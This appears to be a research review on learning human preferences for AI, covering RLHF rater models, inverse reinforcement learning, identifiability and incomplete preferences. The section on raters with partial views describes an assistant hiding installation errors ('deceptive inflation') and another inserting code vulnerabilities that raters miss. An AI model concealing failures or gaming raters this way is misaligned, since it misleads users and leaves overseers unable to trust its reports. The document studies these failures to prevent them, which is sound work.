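Disagreement is less of a problem when it affects every answer alike. If raters' opinions of each answer vary around its average in the same way, and independently from one answer to the next, the fitted scores generally rank answers by average utility. The chatbot example breaks this condition because the poorer raters care so much about grants in particular. Even when the condition holds, treating average utility as the right target is a normative assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gives full weight to strong preferences could cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

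One proposal is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, to find out where hidden context matters. A test of this method used a data set from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness comparisons. When it was trained on both kinds mixed together without labels, the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that something was missing from the data.

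The mixture also affected how reward models judged harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version that judged each answer by the low end of its estimated distribution of scores did so 13% of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers.

These distributions can reveal disagreement, but the theorem about average utility still applies. The method has to assume a form for the distributions, and it treats the scores of the two answers in a comparison as independent draws, even though the same rater judges both.

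### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that can hide error messages while it installs a program, so that a failed installation leaves an empty log. The rater sees only the log. Suppose half of all attempts fail (all numbers here are invented). A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −3, and a failure with the message hidden −4, because the user doesn't learn that anything went wrong. Not trying at all is worth 0 and also leaves an empty log.

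An attempt is worth 1.5 on average with normal logging and 1 with errors hidden. But a rater who sees an empty log has to guess what happened. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, she values the log at −0.8, which is much better than a visible error. Her ratings therefore make hiding errors look worth 2.6, so training will favour it. To prevent this, she would have to think that chance was above 75%.

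Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The AI looks better to the rater than it would under the best policy, and she overestimates its performance by more. They also define *overjustification*, in which the AI does worse than the best policy in order to be underestimated less. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because the rater would assume a silent success meant the job wasn't done. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the rater, and training on her ratings selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults.

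The faults would disappear if the rater knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, since she could then work out its average performance without looking at any logs. More realistically, the developer could model her beliefs. A rating then counts as evidence about what she thought the AI had done, not what it actually did. If $o$ and $o'$ are two logs and $G$ is the total reward, the model becomes

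$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,o]-\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,o'])\big)},$$

where the averages use the rater's beliefs and $\beta$ is the noise parameter.

Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer her preferences. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two settings are equally likely, her ratings fit a value of 6 for a success under both settings just as well as a value of 12 with errors hidden and 0 without. Under the second set of values, hiding errors would be worth 4 per attempt and normal logging −1.5, so the developer could still end up training the assistant to hide errors.

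In general, a change to the total rewards doesn't affect the ratings if, for each thing the rater might see, the change averages to zero under her beliefs. Lang and colleagues call these changes the *ambiguity*. Potential shaping leaves the best policy the same as long as the environment doesn't change, but these changes can alter the best policy even in the same environment.

They simulated four cases, two for each of the examples with logs. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, and a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory allowed several reward functions, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. This is more encouraging than the general theorems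 on misspecification, though the error can still be large if the ratings barely distinguish some of the possible rewards.

### Modelling what the rater believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a rater thinks in terms of a few features and gives each one a weight, since nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Someone rating computer code might consider security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They assume the developer knows which features each piece of code actually has and which ones the rater believes it has, but not the weights.

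In one example, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she thinks all four are free of vulnerabilities, her ratings are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive weight, which would mean she wants them. An AI trained on preferences inferred from her ratings might therefore add vulnerabilities on purpose.

One more piece of code can fix this. Suppose it is valid and has a vulnerability that she notices, and she rates it −2. She gave 3 to the valid code whose vulnerability she missed. She believes the two differ only in the vulnerability, so its weight must be −5. Her mistake about the earlier code does no harm because the developer knows what she believed. A developer who ignored her beliefs would see two pieces of code with identical features and ratings of 3 and −2, and would have to treat the difference as noise.

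The general condition uses two lists of features. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ hold the true features of $\xi$, which is anything the AI might do, and let $\epsilon(o)$ hold the features that the rater believes are present in $o$, which is something she rates. The ambiguity vanishes if every $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the lists she believed,

$$\lambda(\xi)=\sum_o z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o).$$

The true value of $\xi$ is then the same weighted sum of her ratings. Suppose she gives 4 to code that is simple, valid and free of vulnerabilities. Simple and valid code with a vulnerability must be worth $4+(-2)-3=-1$, even if she would never spot the problem.

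If the weights could be anything, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But knowing something about the weights in advance can make up for missing ratings. In Lang and Forré's example, a child rates stories, and four suitable stories are enough to identify the weights on four features. If the developer knows that the weight on scariness is always the opposite of the weight on moral lessons, three can be enough.

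Lang and Forré accept that developers will not know a rater's features and beliefs exactly. A substitute model also works if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A richer substitute is more likely to meet the first requirement but may fail the second, because its ambiguity is at least as large as the correct model's. They suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, in which other researchers have found features that people can interpret, but leave testing this to future work.

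Finding out what the rater believed is the harder problem. In the code example, someone had to know that she missed a vulnerability. A developer could learn about her blind spots by planting known vulnerabilities in code for her to rate. But the method is meant for cases where an AI writes code that no available expert fully understands, and she may make different mistakes in those cases.

### Judging the decision or the outcome

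When an AI takes many steps, raters often compare short segments of its behaviour. The usual model assumes that raters add up the rewards within each segment and tend to prefer the segment with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this model misses much of what people care about. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both add up to −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be indifferent between them.

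Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge each segment by its regret, which here means how much value its actions lose compared with the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$Q^*$ is the long-run value of an action, as before, and $V^*$ is the long-run value of the best available action, so the best action adds nothing to the sum. The probability that a rater picks the segment with less regret is a logistic function of the difference in regret between the two segments, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

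If raters do judge this way, unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments identify the optimal policies, because the segments that raters rank highest are the ones with zero regret. These segments contain only optimal actions, and every optimal action appears in at least one of them. This holds even if raters never make errors and the discount factor is unknown.

With summed reward, the optimal policies can remain unidentified. Suppose a gamble pays either $r$ or −10 with equal chances, and the safe option pays 0. Raters who judge by rewards and never make errors will prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if $r$ is above 10. Raters who judge by regret would prefer the safe option to either outcome of the gamble at 9, and either outcome to the safe option at 11. (Logistic errors would help in the first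 case, because their frequency would depend on the size of $r$.)

Raters' errors don't help when a task can end early, because adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, however, this addition changes the reward to +1, so the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. The comparisons also can't reveal the discount factor if each segment is a single step, because it then has no effect on the summed reward.

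To see whether the regret model or the summed-reward model describes people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They taught the participants a game in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move lowers its total. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the reward functions learned with it produced better policies, even though the researchers had gathered extra comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward model led to policies worse than acting at random.

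The regret model also makes the strong assumption that raters can recognise the best action when they see it. Knox and colleagues made the game difficult enough that people often couldn't, and the model still did better. But a rater less skilled than the AI might mistake a good but unfamiliar move for a blunder.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

Another approach is to keep the behavioural model and get raters to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They showed some people each segment's summed reward or regret while they chose, and taught others to calculate one of the two and choose by it. For a third set of people, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"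 to encourage judging by summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret. The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended rule, with and without each intervention.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
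| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, regret matched people's choices better than summed reward in all four experiments. Showing people the figures had a large effect, but this requires already knowing the reward function, so it could not work in practice. Teaching worked well within the same game. In the new game, teaching regret had no effect on people's choices. They may have been tired, since they reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught the simpler rule. In a version of the game with random events, changing the question had little effect on how well choices matched the intended rule.

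Each group had only nine or ten people, except when the figures were on screen. The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat each comparison as separate evidence even though each person made about 50. The researchers also replaced people who failed a comprehension or attention check. In the first teaching experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the group taught summed reward and 9 of 19 from the untaught group, but only 1 of 11 from the group taught regret. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they had learned.

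Teaching people to follow the model did not always improve the inferred rewards. Reward functions learned from people taught to judge by regret led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from untaught people. Teaching people to judge by summed reward in the same game made the results worse, even though they followed that rule much more closely. The researchers attribute this to the identification problems that Knox and colleagues had described, which remain even when raters fit the model perfectly.

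Such training may change the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change only how people turn their reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't show whether this works for people's own values, because the researchers told everyone what each event in the game was worth. The people who learned to judge by summed reward also answered a different question, about which path had the highest score so far. Their answers show that they could follow an instruction and add up a score, but not that they could report what they wanted.

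Some evidence suggests that people's own judgement differed from the rule they had learned. They rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 among people taught summed reward and 6.3 among those taught regret. If raters of a real AI system learned a rule they only half agreed with, the developer would get more consistent data about the rule but less information about the raters.

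The wording of a question affects raters' answers, much as defaults and other frames affect choices in economics, so leaving raters alone does not solve the problem either. Raters asked "Which path do you prefer?", for example, must each decide what to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI. A clearer question seems easier to defend than a taught rule, since it can specify what to judge without specifying which answer is right.

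The researchers suggest that developers could also ask more than one question and keep the answers separate. Someone asked about outcomes would say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, but the same person asked about decisions might say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer who recorded both answers would learn something about what the person wants and which risks are worth taking to get it.

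## Gathering evidence that narrows the set

When the remaining candidates recommend different actions, the analyst needs situations in which the candidates predict different choices, or evidence other than choices, because more records of the same behaviour won't help.

### The same person in different environments

The person who moves between A and B stays in A 87% of the time whether the potential at B is 0 or 10. If the door out of A jams, both of her actions leave her in A, so her choice depends only on the immediate rewards. She would then choose to stay 73% of the time if the potential is 0, and about once in 3,000 times if it is 10. Watching her briefly while the door is jammed therefore identifies all her rewards, up to a constant.

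Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for the entropy-based model. They assume that the person has the same reward function in two environments and that the analyst knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor in each. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the long-run values of each situation in the two environments, and the noise parameter is 1, then

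$$\ln\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s')\;=\;\ln\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

Each side equals $R(s,a)$. The only unknowns are the values, two for each situation, and each action in each situation gives one equation. If the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the rewards up to a constant or have no solution, in which case some assumption is false.

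Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check before anyone collects behaviour. With $P^i_a$ for the transition matrix of action $a$ in environment $i$, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

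The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. In the door example, the rank is 3, the number required for two situations. The condition also held in all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 situations and five actions.

Evidence that passes the test can still be weak. A door that jams only 1% of the time passes too, but the person would stay in A 86.9% of the time with a potential of 0 and 85.8% with a potential of 10. The analyst would need roughly 4,000 of her choices in A to tell the two potentials apart. If her habits had shifted by one percentage point for some other reason, the inferred rewards would be badly wrong.

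Some parts of a person's reward function can't be inferred from behaviour, however many environments we observe the person in. A commuter may enjoy sunny mornings more than rainy ones, but she can't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunshine in her reward function never changes her choice between train and bus. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour can't identify the full reward function whenever the situation includes something that, like the weather, changes independently of what the person does.

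Predicting a person's behaviour in a new environment is easier than identifying her rewards. It requires only that watching her there would not narrow down her possible rewards any further. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid while the wind pushed it about. Observing it in four environments with different winds was enough to predict its behaviour under any other wind, although its rewards remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment, two environments were enough to identify the reward function only once the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.

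### Environments designed to be informative

An analyst who can choose the environments an agent acts in needs surprisingly few of them to infer its preferences. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square $x$. The agent may also like a square $y$ on the way, but its route doesn't show this. By moving the walls, the analyst can learn that the agent does like $y$, and that it goes there instead when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four.

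If the experimenter can arrange whatever transitions they like, Amin and Singh's method starts with two knockout tournaments, in which the agent chooses between pairs of places, to find its favourite and least favourite. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining place and a gamble between those two. Suppose the agent prefers the park to an even chance of the best or worst place, but prefers the gamble once the chance of the best place is 75%. The park's reward is then between 50% and 75% of the way from worst to best, and each further choice halves the range. One experiment can test many places at once, so for 16 places, the experimenter can locate every reward to within 1% of the full range using four rounds for each tournament and seven rounds of gambles.

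These agents never make mistakes, so their choices leave the scale of the rewards open, and a reward of zero everywhere still fits.

Few people would let an analyst rearrange their surroundings like this, but those surroundings vary somewhat in ordinary life. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, in which travellers had traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

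### What new environments cannot correct

All these methods attribute every change in behaviour to the change in the environment, so someone who behaves the same because she hasn't noticed the change can look like someone who doesn't care about its consequences. Suppose the person in A hasn't noticed that the door is jammed and still chooses to stay 87% of the time. An analyst who assumes that she knows will infer a reward of −0.9 for trying to leave A and 1 for moving from B, when both are really 0. Those rewards fit her behaviour in both environments exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the data.

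If she could respond to each environment in any way at all, no number of environments would rule out even one reward function. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model. They extend the results to a family of similar models, but leave open whether any of these describes people better. New environments also do little to reveal a mistake that a person makes everywhere. The smoker probably smokes at home, at work and on holiday, and an analyst who assumes that he chooses well will infer each time that he has good reason to smoke.

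### People with different horizons

Two people with the same tastes but different discount factors can provide the same kind of evidence as two environments. Suppose the gym-goer, whose discount factor is 0.9, has a friend with a discount factor of 0.5 who attends on 64% of evenings. Let $x$ be the immediate advantage of exercise over staying at home and $y$ the value of feeling better the next day. Their attendance gives

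$$x+0.9y=1.386,\qquad x+0.5y=0.586,$$

so $y$ is 2 and $x$ is −0.414. With only one of the men, the analyst had to know $y$ in advance.

If the analyst wrongly puts the friend's discount factor at 0.7, the equations give 4 for $y$ and −2.21 for $x$. This answer is also unique and fits perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is general. With wrong discount factors, there may be no reward function that fits, or a single one that is false.

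They therefore tried to infer the discount factors along with the rewards. They tested every combination of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, in three small simulated worlds with three experts each. Only the true combination allowed any reward function to fit. They then used only two of the experts in one of these worlds. Every combination fitted, each with its own reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions worked badly in new tasks.

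A third gym-goer would not help in the example above, because his attendance adds one equation and his discount factor adds one unknown. Each expert in the simulations made choices in several situations, and so added more equations than unknowns.

The assumption of shared tastes is harder to defend. Intensive-care teams differ in how soon they take patients off ventilators, and Yao and colleagues treat early removal as a sign of a short horizon. But a doctor might remove the ventilator early because she worries more than her colleagues about infection. An analyst who assumed all the doctors had the same reward function would mistake her concern for a short horizon.

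### Decisions with no obvious answer

A doctor who sends home a patient with no sign of a heart attack reveals almost nothing about her priorities, since any doctor would do the same. *Inverse decision theory* uses a person's decisions to infer how they trade off two kinds of error. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that this trade-off can be identified when the right decision is unclear, but not when it is always obvious.

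Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of $c$ to treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ to failing to treat a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ for treating the patient and $q(1-c)$ for sending the patient home, so treatment is at least as good when $q$ is at least $c$. If she treats everyone with a risk of 12% or more and nobody with a risk below 10%, her $c$ lies between 0.10 and 0.12, so she considers a missed heart attack between seven and nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If her tests were always conclusive, every risk would be 0% or 100%, and any value of $c$ between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions.

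Patients close to her threshold are the most informative. If about 1% of patients fall within each one-point band of risk around it, Laidlaw and Russell's bound implies that 370 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If only 0.1% do, the bound rises to about 3,700 decisions.

The method can allow for a doctor who overlooks part of the evidence. Suppose she never looks at the heart tracing. An analyst who uses the tracing to calculate each patient's risk will see her treat some low-risk patients and send home some higher-risk ones, so no threshold will fit. If the analyst recalculates the risks using only the information she uses, a threshold will fit. An analyst who doesn't know what she overlooks can consider several possibilities, but this requires a further technical condition and more data. Assuming only that her decisions are close to the best ones is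 not enough, however many the analyst observes.

The analyst must also know what the doctor believes the risks are. If the doctor thinks every risk is twice its true value and treats patients whose risk she puts at 20% or more, her threshold will appear to be 10%. The analyst will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad.

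### Models that include known biases

An analyst can list the ways people might choose badly and infer the bias along with the preferences. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away is weighted by $1/(1+kd)$. If $k=1$ and each step is a day, \$100 now is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, but \$110 in 31 days is worth more than \$100 in 30. Such discounting would explain why Alice stopped for donuts. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

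She may also have taken a longer route because she was heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The method can keep both explanations because it assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs, biases and noise. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Background information can make one explanation seem more plausible than the others. Unlike the 31 people who knew nothing about Alice, 120 people in another experiment learned that the walker knew the area and saw her choose the cafe on two earlier occasions. They judged temptation the most plausible of four explanations, with the walker either giving in to it or taking the longer route to avoid it.

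The answer still depends on the analyst's initial assumptions. For example, when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy choices, their model gave a higher probability that the fictional diner preferred the cafe. They also leave the discount for delay out of what they count as a person's preferences, which is a normative assumption, as it was for Ana and Ben.

The analyst's list of possible biases may also omit the one the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. If the only bias the analyst considers is a weakness for immediate rewards, the best explanation may be that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant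 trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases without listing them. They trained a neural network to predict a person's policy from a grid and its rewards, assuming that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still left a reward function indistinguishable from its negation, so they tested adding either the assumption that the analyst knows the person's rewards in some tasks or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

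The researchers simulated 12 people, two for each of six ways of planning. One way of planning was optimal, and the other five had different biases. In each pair, one person chose without noise and the other chose noisily. In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 grids and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the version that assumed people were close to optimal, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted to the person's behaviour. The table shows how much of the greatest possible reward a program earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

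| How the analyst modelled the person | People without noise | Noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started near optimal and then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumed near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

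Learning the bias gave the best results overall, but for people without noise it did no better than assuming they were optimal. An exact calculation did better than both for those people, even though five of the six were biased, because the network only approximated planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, though they expected better networks to reduce the loss. The exact calculation did badly with noisy people, and Shah and colleagues did not report a version designed for them.

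The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential, because without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the program earned less than 3% of the possible reward. Knowing some rewards avoids that assumption, but the researchers knew them because they had written them. For a real person, someone would have to decide what that person wanted in thousands of tasks. The researchers also caution that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a network that learned how someone drives might be wrong about how that person saves money.

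### Asking about beliefs and mistakes

Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their beliefs, as probabilities, instead of assuming that those beliefs are correct. The gym-goer, for example, always expects to feel better after exercise but does so only half the time. If he reports his expectation, the analyst will no longer conclude that he likes exercise itself more than staying at home. Even a rough answer would be enough, as long as it was above 77%.

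The analyst still has to assume that he acts on the belief he reports. He may think more carefully when asked than when deciding whether to go out. If he learned the true odds, he would go out on 62% of evenings instead of 80%. A helper must also decide whether to serve the choices he makes now or those he would make with that knowledge, which is a normative question.

Reports about mistakes can separate explanations that fit all the same choices, but only if the analyst accepts a stronger normative assumption. If the smoker says that his ten o'clock cigarette is a mistake and the analyst believes him, the analyst can rule out the greedy explanation, on which the smoker wants the cigarette; the indifferent one, on which nothing he does can be a mistake; and the negated craving, on which refraining would be worse for him. The craving explanation remains, but so does the anti-greedy one, on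 which he always does what he likes least. To rule that out, the analyst could ask about something the smoker gets right, such as putting on a coat when it is cold.

Believing the smoker means treating his judgement as better evidence of what he wants than his smoking is. This seems reasonable if he says the same thing on different days and in different moods, but less so if he says it only to his doctor. People may also fail to recognise their mistakes, so a lack of regret doesn't prove that a choice was right.

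### Evidence about internal processes

Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an analyst can find out what the agent would do in any situation. With *white-box* access, the analyst can also follow the steps of the agent's algorithm. *Structured white-box* access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

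White-box access can rule out a false account of the mechanism, but the analyst could still label its parts as beliefs and preferences in many ways. Requiring both beliefs and preferences to feed into the choice of action is not enough, since swapping the two labels leaves the diagram unchanged. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help either, because it tends to put almost the whole agent into one part, as with the indifferent planner.

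Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. He hopes a few will be enough for an algorithm to work out the rest, but thinks beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled for that.

One commenter questioned whether preferences are part of the agent, since they might exist only in an observer's description of it. Another thought that any intelligent observer would find the idea of preferences useful. When hockey teams change ends, for instance, it is much easier to say that each team still wants to score than to describe every player's new movements. Armstrong replied that this might be true, but only empirical work could show whether an observer without human intuitions would divide up an agent the way people do.

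### Choosing what to collect

The costs in the table are rough and vary with the problem.

| Evidence | Cost | Main assumption | What the analyst gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several environments | High, unless they vary naturally | The person's rewards stay the same, and the behavioural model holds in each environment | Separates immediate rewards from later ones |
| People with different horizons | Low if records exist | They all have the same rewards | Rewards, and sometimes discount factors |
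| Uncertain decisions | Low if the risks are known | The person judges the risks correctly, given the information used | The trade-off between two kinds of error |
| A model with listed biases | Moderate | The list includes the right bias and correctly says what counts as a mistake | Separates preference from temptation and ignorance |
| A learned bias | Thousands of examples | The bias is the same across tasks, and the person is near-optimal or some rewards are known | Can allow for biases that nobody has listed |
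| Stated beliefs | Low | People act on the beliefs they report | Separates beliefs from rewards |
| Reported mistakes | Low | The person's judgement of the choice is correct | Separates explanations that predict the same choices |
| Internal processes | Very high for people, lower for software | Rules for labelling the parts | Excludes false accounts of the mechanism |

When the number of experiments is limited, Amin and Singh recommend choosing them one at a time. For each available environment, the analyst works out how much of the identified set the least helpful result would eliminate, then picks the environment where this amount is largest. They prove that this rule eliminates nearly as much of the set as the best possible plan, using only slightly more experiments.

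A smaller set is not always more useful, because the eliminated candidates may all have supported the same action while those that remain still support different ones. Someone deciding whether to buy the smoker cigarettes or nicotine patches could learn a great deal about his taste in tobacco without getting any closer to an answer. Asking him which cigarettes he regrets would take almost no effort and could settle the choice, if the helper is willing to trust his answer.

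## Acting on a set of possible preferences

A helper that has asked every question worth asking may still have several candidate reward functions that differ on which action is best. The right next step depends partly on why several candidates remain. The person may have one definite preference that the helper doesn't know, or their preferences may be incomplete. If they are incomplete, no single reward function describes them, and more evidence will never reduce the set to one.

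### Not knowing a preference and not having one

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good, which they call a *preferential gap*. A reward function can't represent a preferential gap because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equal.

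Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, while moving scores 2 and 8. If she were indifferent, a bonus that raised the security of moving to 8.1 would make her move. If she has a preferential gap, she still prefers neither option after the bonus, because staying is still better for freedom and moving is still better for security.

Such gaps seem to be real. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites two experimental studies that found incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that in one of them, by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference, though some may have done so for reasons other than incomplete preferences.

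Most data sets hide the gaps in people's preferences because they record choices people were forced to make. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suppose that someone forced to choose between two options weighs freedom against security, with a slightly different weight each time. If her weight on freedom varies evenly around one half, she will choose each option about half the time. They prove that a perfectly rational person who chooses this way looks like someone who makes random errors.

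An analyst may still be able to tell whether a person has more than one scale of value or just chooses noisily. Suppose the person can also move to a country that scores 7.9 for freedom and 1.9 for security, and her own country scores higher on both. If she has more than one scale of value, she will always stay, whatever weight she gives each score. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1 and values the average of the two scores, she will stay only about 52% of the time. Someone who is inconsistent about trade-offs but reliable when there is nothing to trade off therefore probably has more than one scale of value.

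Letting people say that they can't choose is easier. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a person could keep more than one option from each set offered. From 100 such choices, a program learned the shape of the person's two hidden utility functions. An AI can therefore be uncertain about an incomplete preference, just as it can about a complete one. But people may also decline to choose because two options are too similar to tell apart, and then a clearer description might be enough.

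If the person has a definite preference, the helper should look for evidence of it and can sensibly assign a probability to each candidate. If her preferences are incomplete, a 50% probability that she "really" wants freedom doesn't correspond to any fact about her. A helper that forced her to answer and then planned her life around the answer would be relying on however she happened to weigh the options at that moment. It would do better to discard any option that is worse than another on every count, show her the rest and explain what she would give up by choosing each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so thinking about the options may help her form one. If the helper has to act and can't reach her, it can choose any of the remaining options without making a mistake by her own standards.

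### Four decision rules

Suppose a helper has to book a holiday for a woman whose past trips fit two reward functions equally well. Under $R_1$ she travels for the walking, and under $R_2$ for the quiet. The table shows what three holidays would be worth to her under each function.

| Holiday | Under $R_1$ | Under $R_2$ | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trek | 12 | 1 | **6.5** | 1 | 4 |
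| Hill village | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | **3** |
| Spa | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 7 |

The most cautious rule is to act only where all the candidate reward functions agree. Here no holiday is at least as good as the others under both reward functions, so this rule selects none. The other three rules always select an option, and here each selects a different holiday.

The helper can *average under a prior*, which means weighting each payoff by the probability of the reward function and choosing the highest total. With equal probabilities, it books the trek. It can choose the *best worst case* by comparing the lowest payoff of each holiday, and book the spa. Or it can choose the *least maximal regret*,

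$$\min_a\,\max_R\,\Big[\max_b U_R(b)-U_R(a)\Big],$$

where $U_R(a)$ is the payoff of option $a$ under reward function $R$. The village is worth 3 less than the trek if $R_1$ is true and 2 less than the spa if $R_2$ is true, so its largest regret is 3, the lowest of the three.

Calculating the average requires a prior, which the data don't provide. If the probability of $R_1$ were below 40%, the village would have a higher average than the trek, and if it were below a third, the spa would have the highest average of all. The other two rules don't require probabilities, but extreme candidates influence them heavily. If the set contained every possible reward function, no policy could reduce the largest regret below half its greatest possible value, so the regret rule would be of little use.

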